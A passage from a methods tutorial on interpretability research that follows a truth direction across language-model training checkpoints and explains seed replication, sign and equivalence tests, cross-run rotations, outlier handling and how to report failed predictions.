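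The effect of giving relevant data more weight can depend on when in training it happens. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave extra weight to tokens that induction heads predict, in a small model that normally formed these heads around step 7,000. Doing so for 500 steps from step 4,000 or 5,000 sped up learning, and heads formed as early as step 5,000. Doing so earlier delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. These results contradict the prediction that more relevant data always makes a mechanism form earlier, even though the data do drive the mechanism.

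### Suppressing the truth direction

The researcher can adapt these designs to her own case. At a chosen layer, she adds a penalty on the gap between true and false statements in a labelled batch:

loss = next-token loss + α‖μ_true − μ_false‖² / V,

where V is the total variance of the activations. Without V, the model could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking all its activations. She keeps the penalty on until step 10,000 in some runs and step 20,000 in others. If the model needs the direction to answer correctly, its answers should start to improve only after she lifts the penalty, and later in the runs where she lifts it later. If they improve on the usual schedule, the model doesn't need this direction at this layer.

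A control run should penalise the gap between familiar and unfamiliar statements instead, with α adjusted so that the loss on ordinary text rises by the same amount. She should also fit probes at every other layer, because training may move the distinction to a layer the penalty doesn't cover. *Anatomy of Post-Training* suggests a similar shift as a possible reason why its steering vector became less effective in models trained with it. If the answers improve but probes can still read truth at another layer, the experiment has ruled out one location for the mechanism and left the rest of the explanation open.

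## Repeating the test across random seeds

Suppose the truth direction passes every test in one training run. It appears by step 20,000, it aligns with w_a − w_b more closely than the familiarity direction does, and projecting it out changes the model's answers. The researcher can then make a claim about that run, but she has only one observation to support the more general claim that this kind of training produces such a direction.

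### What counts as a repeat

Her decision rule used a 95% interval for D, the difference between the two alignments, computed by resampling the statements. The interval shows how much D would vary with other statements in the same network, but not how much it would vary between networks. A hundred checkpoints from the same run don't show that either, because each inherits the weights of the one before. If a chance event at step 500 made the direction form early, it affects every later checkpoint.

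Suppose D varies between runs with standard deviation σ_run, and repeated measurements of one run vary with standard deviation σ_meas. If she makes k independent measurements in each of R runs, their average has a standard error of

√(σ_run²/R + σ_meas²/(Rk)).

Suppose the quantity being measured varies across training runs with a standard deviation of σ_run = 0.10, and repeated measurements of the same run vary with a standard deviation of σ_meas = 0.05. Measuring one run 100 times estimates the mean across runs with a standard error of 0.100, while measuring ten runs once each gives a standard error of 0.035. Extra measurements within a run reduce only the error from measurement noise. With a single run, σ_run can't be estimated at all.

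Papers often report results "over five seeds" without explaining which random choices those seeds control.

| Seed | What it changes | What repeating it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The network before training | Variation between runs |
| Data order | The text the model reads at each step | Variation between runs |
| Probe fitting | The probe's starting weights and the order of its examples | Stability of the probe in one network |
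| Data split | Which statements train the probe and which test it | Dependence on the choice of statements |
| Random controls | The random directions or shuffled labels in the matched null | Precision of the null |

Only the first two produce a new run. The others still matter, because an unlucky measurement seed can distort the result for a run. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a control that switched off randomly chosen attention heads in Pythia 1B. With the original seed, the control scored 36% on an induction test. Eight more seeds averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. Repeating the check on OLMo 1B changed the score by only about one percentage point. The extra seeds corrected the control's value for Pythia 1B, but all nine measurements came from one trained model.

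PolyPythias changes the initial weights and the data order together. EleutherAI prefers to call the data order "batch composition" because its software shuffles whole documents before packing them into training sequences. Each seed therefore produces different sequences, not just a different order of the same ones. A researcher who counts how often two halves of a fact appear in the same sequence has to repeat the count for each seed.

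Resuming a run several times from one checkpoint is a middle option between measuring the same run again and training a new one. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the weights or the optimizer state of a 77-million-parameter model, then continued training the changed and unchanged copies on identical batches. When they made the change at step 2,000, the copies' most likely next token differed in about 27% of cases after 1,000 further steps. When they made it at step 4,000, the figure was 1 to 1.5%. The average difference in loss was at most 0.06 nats, so the loss curve would not have shown the divergence.

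A researcher who resumes a run on altered data should also resume it on the original data, with and without a tiny perturbation. If the perturbation changes the truth direction as much as the altered data does, she can't attribute the change to the data. More branches from the same checkpoint make this comparison more precise, but they all share the training before it. Liu and colleagues therefore treated repeated perturbations at one checkpoint as dependent and reported their results by checkpoint. When they repeated the experiment with three training seeds, the sensitive checkpoint came at step 2,000 in one, 1,500 in another and 3,500 in the third. An intervention at step 2,000 may thus fall in a sensitive period of one run and a less sensitive period of another.

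### How often one run gets the sign wrong

A comparison based on single runs can easily put two conditions in the wrong order. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens when comparing two training datasets by how susceptible the resulting models are to jailbreaks. They had six models for each of 25 datasets, from three pre-training runs with two rounds of safety training each. When they chose one model per dataset, 23.4% of comparisons gave the opposite order to the six-model averages.

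Reversals occurred because a single model's result typically differed from its dataset's long-run average by 3.44 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the datasets' averages was only 3.5 points. Averaging one model from each of three pre-training runs reduced the error to 1.99 points. The true rate of reversals is probably somewhat above 23.4%, because each six-model average includes the model under test. The 23.4% figure applies to jailbreaks and to these datasets. The rate for a truth direction depends on the size of the effect relative to σ_run.

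In the same experiment, one effect can be consistent across seeds while another changes sign. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes training three-billion-parameter models on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. In three seeds, this raised the average benchmark score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A researcher who used only one seed could have reported that the brackets helped grammar or that they harmed it, depending on the seed.

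### How many runs have to agree

The simplest test across runs counts how many of them support the prediction. For the earlier decision rule, a run supports it if D is above 0.10. The sign test asks how surprising the count would be if each run were equally likely to fall above or below that threshold. The chance that at least k of n runs fall on one chosen side is

[C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

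where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Doubling this gives the two-sided p-value, which allows for a surprising result in either direction. If five of five runs agree, p = 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625. For nine of ten, there are ten ways to have one exception and one way to have none, so p = 2 × 11/1,024 = 0.021.

| Runs that agree | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0625 |
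| 6 of 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.109 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.021 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.002 |

With five runs, even perfect agreement does not reach significance at the 5% level. This limits MultiBERTs for any question about the course of training, because only five of its seeds have intermediate checkpoints. Parc's six seeds can reach the 5% level only if they all agree. PolyPythias has six 160M runs for separating the effects of the initial weights and the data order, three for each. These are too few to test whether either factor causes an effect, but they can show roughly how much each one changes an onset.

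PolyPythias has ten runs per size, so a two-sided sign test can reach significance at the 0.05 level if one run goes against the prediction, but not if two do. If the researcher used one seed as a pilot to set her thresholds, nine remain, and eight of nine matching the prediction gives p = 0.039. A one-sided test needs fewer runs, since five of five gives p = 0.031. She can use one if she stated the direction in advance, but she then can't count a strong result in the opposite direction as a finding.

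Failing the test is weak evidence that an effect is absent. If D exceeds 0.10 in 80% of all possible runs, the chance that it will do so in at least nine of ten runs is only 38%. If it exceeds 0.10 in 90% of all possible runs, the chance is 74%. She can therefore plan to call the prediction supported if D exceeds 0.10 in at least nine of the ten runs, refuted if it falls below 0.10 in at least nine, and undecided otherwise. She should also plan to publish all ten values of D, because runs at 0.09 and −0.40 are counted the same way.

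A t-test uses the size of each effect and can reach significance at the 5% level with fewer runs, but five values are too few to check its assumptions. Pooling the five PolyPythias model sizes gives 50 runs, but they may not be independent. EleutherAI released a shuffled dataset for each seed, so runs with the same seed number at different model sizes may well have read the same text in the same order.

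Testing predictions about covariation between seeds takes more runs than testing predictions about the sign of an effect. With ten runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The onsets also have to differ measurably between runs. If the truth direction appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all ten runs, the onsets can't be told apart from the released checkpoints, and the prediction can't be tested on this suite.

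### Comparing directions between runs

Researchers can't compare truth directions from two runs by computing the cosine between them, because each run has its own coordinates. Suppose we multiply every residual-stream vector by a rotation Q, adjusting the weight matrices that write to the stream to apply Q and those that read from it to undo Q. The network still computes exactly the same outputs. (The learned scales in the normalisation have to be moved into neighbouring weights first, and some types of normalisation allow only rotations that leave one direction fixed.) But the truth direction v becomes Qv, whose cosine with v can take any value.

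In two dimensions, one run might represent truth along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). The raw cosine between these directions is 0 even if the two mechanisms are identical. With hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation nearly always gives a cosine close to zero, so we should expect a low cosine whether or not the two runs learned the same thing.

The best remedy is to compare numbers computed within each run. If v and u are both vectors from the same run, then

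(Qv)·(Qu) = v·u,

so their cosine doesn't depend on the coordinates. D, the AUROC, the onset and the effect of steering all have this property. So does the vector of scores that a run's truth direction assigns to a fixed list of statements. The researcher can correlate those scores between runs, separately for true and false statements, to see whether the same statements are borderline in each. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses the same approach for whole layers. It computes how similar each layer is to every other layer within a run, then compares these tables between three seeds. For models trained only on ordinary text, the average correlation was 0.9955. Neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other in any transformer, so part of that agreement may come from the architecture.

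She can instead fit a rotation between the runs. She passes the same ordinary text through both, collects the centred activations as rows of two matrices H_A and H_B, and finds the rotation R that minimises ‖H_A R − H_B‖². This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of H_Aᵀ H_B is USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. She then compares Rᵀv_A with v_B.

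She has to fit R on data other than the true and false statements. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, so if she fits it on those statements, it can line up the two truth directions simply because that reduces the error. She also needs a null. She can carry directions computed from shuffled labels through the same R, and repeat the whole procedure at step 0, where any agreement comes from the vocabulary and the architecture.

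McCann fitted such rotations between nine Pythia-70M seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant guess. After the rotation, its explained variance was within 0.025 of its value on the original seed. This is good evidence that the seeds have similar internal geometry in different coordinates.

McCann also reports that 98% of the autoencoders' feature directions matched between seeds at a raw cosine above 0.5, with an average best match above 0.9, and takes this as a warning about raw cosine. But if the coordinates differ by a random rotation, such matches shouldn't occur, because the best match among 16,000 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, in which case the agreement would come from a shared measurement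 seed.

### How far the coordinates agree

McCann concludes that the rotation between two seeds is completely random. The main evidence is its distance from no rotation at all, which is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R),

where I is the identity matrix and tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, tr R is close to zero, and the measured distance matched √(2d) to within 0.1%. However, merely shuffling the order of the coordinates gives nearly the same distance, since on average only one coordinate stays in place. McCann's other test, on the eigenvalues of R, has the same weakness, because a shuffle also spreads them almost evenly around a circle. These tests can't exclude the possibility that individual coordinates have counterparts in other runs under different numbers.

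de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested that possibility directly. They recorded two models' activations on 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other on a training portion of the sentences, then measured the correlation of that pair on held-out sentences. They repeated this after rotating one of the models at random. If coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

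Rotating the coordinates lowered the correlation slightly but consistently. Across twelve comparisons with Pythia-160M, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after rotation. The rotated score is high because, with hundreds of coordinates to choose from, one usually resembles any given target. Two seeds of Pythia-160M matched each other better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for unrelated models. A rotation learned from the training sentences gave a far better match on held-out sentences than the original coordinates did. The coordinates of two runs therefore agree slightly more than chance predicts, but much less than they do after a learned rotation.

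To see when this agreement develops, de Varda and colleagues compared two seeds at each of five Pythia sizes over 29 checkpoints. At step 0, the gap between original and rotated coordinates averaged 0.003, with a 95% interval that included zero. By step 143,000 it had reached 0.014, and most of the growth came after about step 30,000. They suggest the Adam optimizer may be responsible, because it scales each weight's update separately and so treats the original coordinates differently from any rotated set. They didn't test this by changing the optimizer.

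The gap grew at all five sizes, and the reported t-test gives p = 0.01. A sign test on the same five results gives p = 0.0625. Each size has only one pair of seeds, so the study doesn't measure how much the gap varies between seed pairs at a given size. In the comparison across model families, all twelve pairs include the same Pythia-160M run, so anything peculiar to that run affects every pair.

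The same dependence arises whenever a researcher compares runs with each other. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them. She could divide the runs into five separate pairs, but then the smallest possible p-value is again 0.0625. She should therefore base her decision on numbers computed within each run, and use fitted rotations to describe how similar the directions are.

### What varied between Pythia runs

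In EleutherAI's study of PolyPythias, most runs of a given size followed the same course. Measures of performance and of linguistic information began to rise around training step 1,000. Probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, mostly levelled off around step 10,000. The average curves correlated at 0.94 or more between model sizes, although any curves that share a trend will correlate highly. Measures of gender bias varied much more between seeds, which EleutherAI attributes to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models.

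Similar accuracy didn't mean similar answers. To compare each seed's multiple-choice answers with those of the original run, EleutherAI used Cohen's κ,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward. With four equally likely options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. EleutherAI suspects that the early peak arose because the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers. Agreement between seeds is therefore not always a sign that they have learned the same thing.

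Seeds 3 and 4 stood out among the 410M runs. EleutherAI standardised the final accuracy on four benchmarks across the ten seeds of each size, and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. This rule is weak on its own, because several of the 200 scores would probably exceed that threshold by chance, and because it can miss real failures. If two of ten runs fail equally badly, they pull the mean towards themselves and widen the spread, so neither can be more than two standard deviations from the mean.

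Two other checks gave better evidence. First, only seeds 3 and 4 had sudden spikes in their training loss. Second, EleutherAI summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their overall size, and fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Seeds 3 and 4 returned to an earlier state, which no other run did, and they had left the usual sequence well before their accuracy dropped.

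The R² of 0.99 at 410M is little evidence that the number of checkpoints in each state predicts final accuracy, because the regression fits five parameters to ten runs, two of which are outliers. At 160M, where there were no outliers, R² was 0.03. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to make a reliable prediction, so it would have saved little computing time.

### When two mechanisms count as the same

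The researcher has to decide what agreement means before counting how many runs agree. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways mechanisms in two networks can correspond. The examples here apply them to the truth direction.

| Correspondence | What the networks share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The mechanism does the same job. | Projecting out the direction changes true-or-false answers in both. |
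| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training. | Both onsets fall between steps 10,000 and 20,000. |
| Positional | It is in the same layer or at the same relative depth. | Both directions are strongest in the middle third of the layers. |
| Relational | It interacts with other parts in the same way. | Both directions form just after the layers that recall facts. |
| Configurational | It has the same geometry in weight or activation space. | The directions align after a fitted rotation. |

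Trott regards only the functional match as strictly necessary, since different networks can do the same job in different ways. The other four kinds of match make a claim more specific and easier to refute, so the plan should state which of them the claim requires.

To try out the scheme, Trott studied 1-back heads, attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. The study followed the strongest 1-back head over 16 checkpoints, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. At every size, attention to the previous token rose at around step 1,000. In larger models, it started rising slightly earlier and ended higher. The heads' positions were less consistent. At 14M, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The checkpoints double in step number over this period, so they give only a rough time for the rise. Trott measured where the heads attended but not what they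 contributed to the model's predictions, so the study didn't test the functional match.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same pattern for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", the first word shows that the second means food. In the main Pythia-14M model, two heads in layer 3 increasingly attended from the ambiguous word to the clarifying one as the model's activations came to match human judgements of meaning. Disabling these heads reduced the match more than disabling two others in the same layer. Rivière and Trott then followed nine more seeds through all 154 checkpoints. Attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in each seed, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest.

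A claim that "layer 3, head 2 resolves ambiguity" would thus fail in about half the seeds, while a claim that some middle-layer head starts attending to the clarifying word by step 2,000 would hold in all nine. They disabled heads only in the main model, so the evidence for the other seeds is again only about attention. They also used the older 14M release, which was trained on different text from the nine seeds.

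These two studies may not be independent evidence, because they may have found some of the same heads in the same seeds. The clarifying word came directly before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary 1-back head would have scored well. When Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" or "sort of" between the two words, one of their two heads mostly attended to the token just before the ambiguous word rather than to the clarifying word.

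Averaging each layer over seeds also causes a problem when the head appears in different layers in different runs. If half the seeds have a strong head in layer 3 and half have one in layer 4, the averages are two moderate curves that describe none of the runs. The researcher should first find the best layer in each run, using statements that she won't use for the test, and then average the results from those layers. The plan has to allow this choice of layer in both the real runs and the shuffled-label controls.

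The ten Pythia seeds share an architecture, a dataset and a learning-rate schedule, so agreement among them supports a claim only about that setup. Trott chose them as the easiest case, reasoning that a mechanism that doesn't recur across these seeds is unlikely to recur more widely.

### Runs that went wrong

Outliers can decide the outcome of a test with ten runs. Suppose the researcher tests her prediction at 410M, and D is above 0.10 in eight runs but below it in seeds 3 and 4. Eight of ten gives p = 0.109, which leaves the prediction undecided. Without the outliers, eight of eight gives p = 0.008. If she decides whether to exclude the outliers after seeing the results, she can choose the outcome she prefers.

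She therefore has to choose an exclusion rule beforehand and base it on something other than the result she is testing. If she excluded runs because their truth direction appeared late, almost any prediction about timing would succeed. Final loss is a better basis. Two bad runs can inflate the standard deviation so much that neither looks unusual, so she can estimate the spread from the runs' median distance from the median loss instead. For normally distributed values, 1.48 times that distance is about one standard deviation, and she might exclude runs whose loss is more than three of these estimated standard deviations above the median. She can also list known problem runs by name, since the faults of seeds 3 and 4 are already public.

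The plan should state whether the main analysis, which decides the verdict, includes the outlier runs, and she should report the results both with and without them. If her claim is about runs that train stably, she can exclude the outliers from the main analysis. If it is about whatever this recipe produces, she should include them, because two of the ten runs at 410M were outliers. She should still check whether the probe worked in those runs, because a run that is unusable under her decision rule counts neither for nor against the prediction.

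## Reporting a failed prediction and repeating the test

Suppose the researcher runs her test and D, the difference between the two alignments, is not above 0.10. A report that she found no evidence for the predicted alignment would be true in four different situations, and readers who want to build on her result need to know which one she was in.

### Four results that sound the same

The intervals in this table are invented, and 0.10 is again the smallest effect of interest.

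| Result | 90% interval for D | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is too small to matter | −0.03 to 0.05 | Truth and familiarity align with the answer tokens about equally well. |
| The effect has the opposite sign | −0.32 to −0.14 | Familiarity aligns better, as the rival account predicted. |
| The data can't decide | −0.20 to 0.25 | Very little about the mechanism |
| The instrument failed its own check | None that means anything | Nothing about the mechanism, though perhaps something about the method |

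Under her decision rule, the first two results would both count as refutations, because both exclude values of D above 0.10. The report should still separate them, because only the second also supports the rival account. Some intervals fall between the two. For example, an interval from −0.15 to 0.02 refutes her prediction but leaves open whether the effect is negligible or reversed, and she should say so.

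Xun's "INDETERMINATE" verdicts belong in the third row. Researchers often report such results as if they belonged in the first row, usually because they have run only a significance test.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A significance test of the hypothesis that the effect is zero can't distinguish the first row from the third, because both intervals contain zero.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that D is 0.10 or more and one of the hypothesis that D is −0.10 or less. If she rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level, she can conclude that D lies between −0.10 and 0.10. Equivalently, she can check whether the whole 90% interval lies inside that range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each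 test leaves 5% in one tail.

In the first row, the estimate is 0.01 and the interval extends 0.04 either side, so the standard error is 0.04/1.645 = 0.024. The estimate is 3.7 standard errors below 0.10 and 4.5 above −0.10. Both distances exceed 1.645, so the effect is too small to matter. In the third row, the estimate is 0.025 and the standard error is 0.137. The distances are 0.5 and 0.9 standard errors, so she can't reject either hypothesis. To have an 80% chance of passing the test when D is zero, she would need a standard error of about 0.034, which would require roughly 16 times as much independent data.

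If her claim is about this kind of training in general, each training run counts as one independent observation. With five runs whose values of D have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 90% interval extends 0.095 either side of the mean, so she could establish equivalence only if the mean fell within 0.005 of zero. With ten runs and the same standard deviation, the interval extends 0.058 either side, which gives her a realistic chance of establishing equivalence.

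An effect can also be clearly above zero but still too small. An interval from 0.02 to 0.07 passes both the equivalence test and the significance test. She should report both results, since another researcher may care about smaller effects than she does.

### When the instrument fails

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* tests whether language models compute intermediate values that they haven't written down, and it includes an instructive failure. If a model computes the result of adding or subtracting two numbers, its activations should track the sum in addition problems and the difference in subtraction problems. A generic mixture of the two numbers would make both readable in either kind of problem. The first version of the test compared how accurately probes read the sum and the difference.

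The paper tried this test on a case where the answer was known. Qwen2.5-7B writes an intermediate value correctly in 91% of prompts, so the value should be in its activations one token earlier. The test scored 0.017, below its threshold, which would have led to the conclusion that the model had not computed the value. The cause was saturation. Probes could read even random functions of the two numbers with 99 to 100% accuracy, so the correct function could not score much higher.

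A replacement test based on shares of variance passed two new checks and gave no false positives in 420 simulated cases without the effect. In small transformers trained from scratch, however, it gave a positive result wherever the value was present, whether or not the model used it there. A positive result is therefore evidence that the value is present, but not that the model uses it.

A known case of this kind serves as a positive control, and its effect should be about as weak as the one the researcher is looking for. In the same paper, an edit to the activations changed Qwen's answer in 79% of cases when the model had to infer an unnamed country from a city. According to the paper, this signal was strong, so the success is little evidence that the edit would detect weaker ones.

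For the truth direction, the researcher can build a positive control. She shuffles the labels to remove the real difference between true and false statements, then shifts the activations labelled "true" along w_a − w_b by the amount that should make D equal 0.10. If her code returns about 0.10 with a narrow interval, a value near zero on the real data is evidence against the predicted effect. If it returns an interval from −0.2 to 0.4, her test can't detect the effect she predicted. She can run this check before looking at the real result.

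### What others need from the report

A report of a failed prediction should include six things so that a reader can check the conclusion and run the next test without contacting the researcher.

1. The original prediction, with its thresholds and the dated record. She should include predictions that she registered and never tested.

2. Every deviation from the plan, and whether she made it before or after seeing the results. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, one planned control model scored 0.78 on its task, just under the required 0.80. The paper says that another model took its place after that result was known.

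3. A positive control, with its strength. Without one, readers can't tell the first row of the table from the fourth.

4. The noise floor, in the same units as the effect. "The steering effect was 0.01" means little until readers know that random directions typically produce 0.03.

5. Results for every seed, including runs that she excluded. An average D of 0.02 could come from ten runs near 0.02, or from five at 0.30 and five at −0.26.

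6. Code and directions. She should publish the vectors themselves, with the layer, token position, normalisation and checkpoint hash for each. In 32-bit precision, one direction for each of the 154 checkpoints in ten 160M runs takes up less than 5 megabytes. Anyone with a different target in mind can then compute new cosines without running the model.

### Four negative results

Some published negative results meet these standards better than others. One researcher trained small transformers on seven kinds of sequence, from Othello games to web-server logs, to test the idea that the residual stream encodes a feature exactly when predicting the next token requires it. The researcher posted two sets of predictions in a public repository before generating or downloading the corresponding data. The first was that a probe on a maze-solving model would not recover the starting cell late in the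 path, since the next move doesn't depend on it. This prediction failed because the probe beat an untrained network by 0.152, when the plan's limit was 0.10.

The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow for attention copying early tokens forward, and registered a second test on the web logs. The weaker hypothesis correctly predicted that the model would retain the size of the first request. It also predicted that the model would not keep a running count of large responses, but that prediction failed by a wide margin (0.29, or 0.22 after controlling for position, which the plan hadn't included).

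The write-up states the original thresholds, labels the unplanned control, and comes with code, prediction files and models. But it gives only averages over five seeds, and without the spread, readers can't judge how clearly 0.152 exceeds 0.10. The instrument check is weaker still. Models trained on real logs and on shuffled logs reached the same perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between), between 1.54 and 1.58. If shuffling destroyed the structure of the logs, a model that had learned that structure should have had lower perplexity on the real ones. Without evidence that the model learned it, readers can conclude less from the failed prediction about what learning a task makes a network encode.

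*Coherence vs Relevance Geometry* tests whether Pythia-160M has a direction that separates context relevant to a problem from context that is coherent but wrong. It reports a negative result, from 126 samples and five-fold cross-validation. For comparison, it reports that a probe at layer 3 separated real text from random noise with an AUROC of 1.00. This confirms that the code runs, but it is a poor positive control for something as subtle as relevance, because text and noise differ so much that almost any method would separate them.

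The sample is also small for a negative claim. If the relevance probe used all 126 samples in two equal classes, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a measured value of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value of 0.58. The bigger problem is that each fold trains the probe on about 101 samples in 768 dimensions, where some direction will normally separate the samples perfectly however they are labeled. The probe could easily miss a faint relevance direction among these accidental ones. The result belongs in the third row unless a control of similar subtlety succeeds with the same number of samples.

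*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* comes closest to the list. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to work out an intermediate value and then an answer, without writing any steps. To test whether the model carried the intermediate value forward by itself, the experiment replaced its entire activations at the five positions between the two with those from a partner problem. A carried value would have produced a particular wrong answer. In this one-sided equivalence test, that answer appeared in 0.3% and 0.2% of pairs for two types of problem, and the upper bounds of 0.7% and 0.6% were below the 2% limit set in advance. The positive control, which replaced the token of the number that differed, produced the predicted answer in 90% and 88% of pairs.

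A second version of the experiment used pairs with different answers and could also detect an answer the model had already worked out. It changed about 8% of answers. The plan required 10% for a positive verdict and an upper bound under 2% for a negative one, so the verdict was "UNCLEAR". At another position, even replacing the whole activation changed nothing, so the paper marked the narrower edit there "UNSCORABLE" rather than counting it as evidence of absence.

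The paper also shows that a preset rule can produce a label that is too confident. Following its rule, the paper labeled one value in another model, Ouro-1.4B, "NOT-USED" after comparing the value's effect with that of a second, related value. Later checks showed that this comparison was weak, and comparing the effect with random edits alone gave an unclear result. The paper keeps the original label in its table but calls the question unresolved in the text, so readers can see both the label and the reason to doubt it.

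The largest of the four studies has the least support for its null result. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the activations of 32 language models. They tested whether models with more accurate probes also scored higher on the BLiMP grammar benchmark. None of the three syntax probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between pronouns such as "himself" and their antecedents showed a significant relation. A control probe trained on word meaning predicted accuracy on that phenomenon about as well, so the researchers suspect the relation was spurious.

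The control probe is a strength because it guards against crediting syntax with what good activations in general would produce. They also published their code. But they conclude that syntactic probing fails to predict performance, which is too broad a claim for 32 models, since a moderate relation could easily exist. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, the 90% interval would run from about −0.30 to 0.30. After correction for 13 comparisons, the strongest correlation for a single phenomenon would need to reach about 0.50 to be significant. Several models also come from the same families, so there are fewer than 32 independent observations. The overall BLiMP scores of the 32 models all lie within about ten percentage points of one another, which leaves little variation to predict.

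None of this evidence comes from following a direction through a language model's checkpoints. Agarwal and colleagues used one data point per model, although their sample included four Pythia sizes. The seven-domain study compared trained networks with untrained ones, and the summary of *Coherence vs Relevance Geometry* mentions no checkpoints. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* considered training order only in 18 small transformers and didn't settle whether the intermediate value came before the answer.

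Checkpoints would have helped Agarwal and colleagues by adding models with much lower grammatical accuracy. The researchers would then have had to account for both measures rising during training.

### Repeating the test in steps

A good report lets another researcher repeat the test, and the order in which she changes things determines what she can learn. If she changes the model, the probe and the prompts all at once and gets a different result, she won't know why.

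| Step | What changes | If the original result doesn't come back |
|---|---|---|
| Same data and code | Only the computer | The report omitted something, a file changed, or the result depended on an error or on rounding. |
| New seeds | Initial weights and data order | The result belonged to one run, or varies too much for one run to establish. |
| Another suite | Training text, tokens, architecture and schedule | The claim covers fewer models than it seemed to, or the test didn't transfer properly. |
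| A better measure | The instrument | The first measure created the effect or hid it. |

The first step needs care because Noël's results varied more across twelve versions of one published procedure than across models. The second researcher should begin by downloading the published directions and recomputing D from them. If D matches but her own directions differ, the problem lies in extracting the activations. Success at this step shows that the report describes the calculation accurately, but it adds no evidence about the mechanism because the repeated calculation would include any error in the original design.

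Training with new seeds tests whether the result extends beyond the original run. The calculations in the previous section determine how many runs to use. A negative result fails to replicate if an effect appears in the new runs. For example, if D is near zero in the first run but above 0.10 in eight of nine new ones, the first run was unusual and the original conclusion was wrong for this kind of training.

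To repeat the test on another suite of models, the second researcher has to decide whether to convert "by step 20,000" into a number of tokens, a number of updates or a level of loss. The positive control also has to succeed on the new models before her result counts as a repeat of the test, because a probe that works on Pythia's activations may fail on another model's.

The last step can overturn a negative result even when all the earlier repetitions supported it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* tested whether the activation at a prompt's last token still contains a digit from the question. Standard probes trained on a few dozen question templates identified the digit 12 to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The paper then made sets of ten prompts that differed only in that digit, and subtracted each set's average activation to remove everything the prompts had in common. The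 same kind of probe then averaged 79 to 88% in three models and scored higher in a fourth. The activations did contain the digit, so repeating the standard probe on new seeds or suites would probably have confirmed the wrong conclusion.

The result that a repetition should reproduce also depends on how the first researcher described the mechanism. Tigges and colleagues found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that a mechanism can persist while its neurons change, so a repetition that looks for the same neurons at a later checkpoint may fail even though the mechanism is intact. The second researcher should first check whether any part of the network does the same job, such as copying a name to the output, and then identify which components do it. The high-level mechanism may also differ between models. Biderman and colleagues cite other work in which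 it did, and the difference visibly affected how the models handled unusual inputs.

### A null result that didn't last

One prediction about memorisation got a different verdict when it was tested with a better measure. Some of the people who built Pythia pictured a transformer as adding new information to its internal space and then gradually integrating it with what is already there. If so, a model should memorise text from late in training more, because it has had less time to integrate that text. This would let developers protect sensitive text by choosing when the model reads it.

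*Pythia* counted a sequence as memorised only if the model, given its first k tokens, produced the next ℓ tokens exactly. The team ran this test on the first 64 tokens of every training sequence and counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512. If memorisation is equally likely throughout training, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. The counts fit this distribution extremely well, and the team concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

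The weakness was their use of a Q–Q plot to judge the fit. The plot sorts the observed counts and compares them with the counts that the distribution predicts. Sorting discards the order of the batches, so a gradual change in the rate shows up only as slightly more spread in the counts.

As an invented example, suppose the rate rises steadily from 3.6 memorised sequences per batch at the start of training to 4.4 at the end. The variance of all the counts together would be 4.05 instead of 4.00, a difference nobody would notice on a plot. But the average would be 3.8 in the first half of training and 4.2 in the second, and with about 286,000 batches, that difference is more than 50 standard errors. Comparing the two halves could therefore have revealed a trend that the chosen test could hardly show. Adding an artificial trend to the counts, as a positive control, would have exposed this problem.

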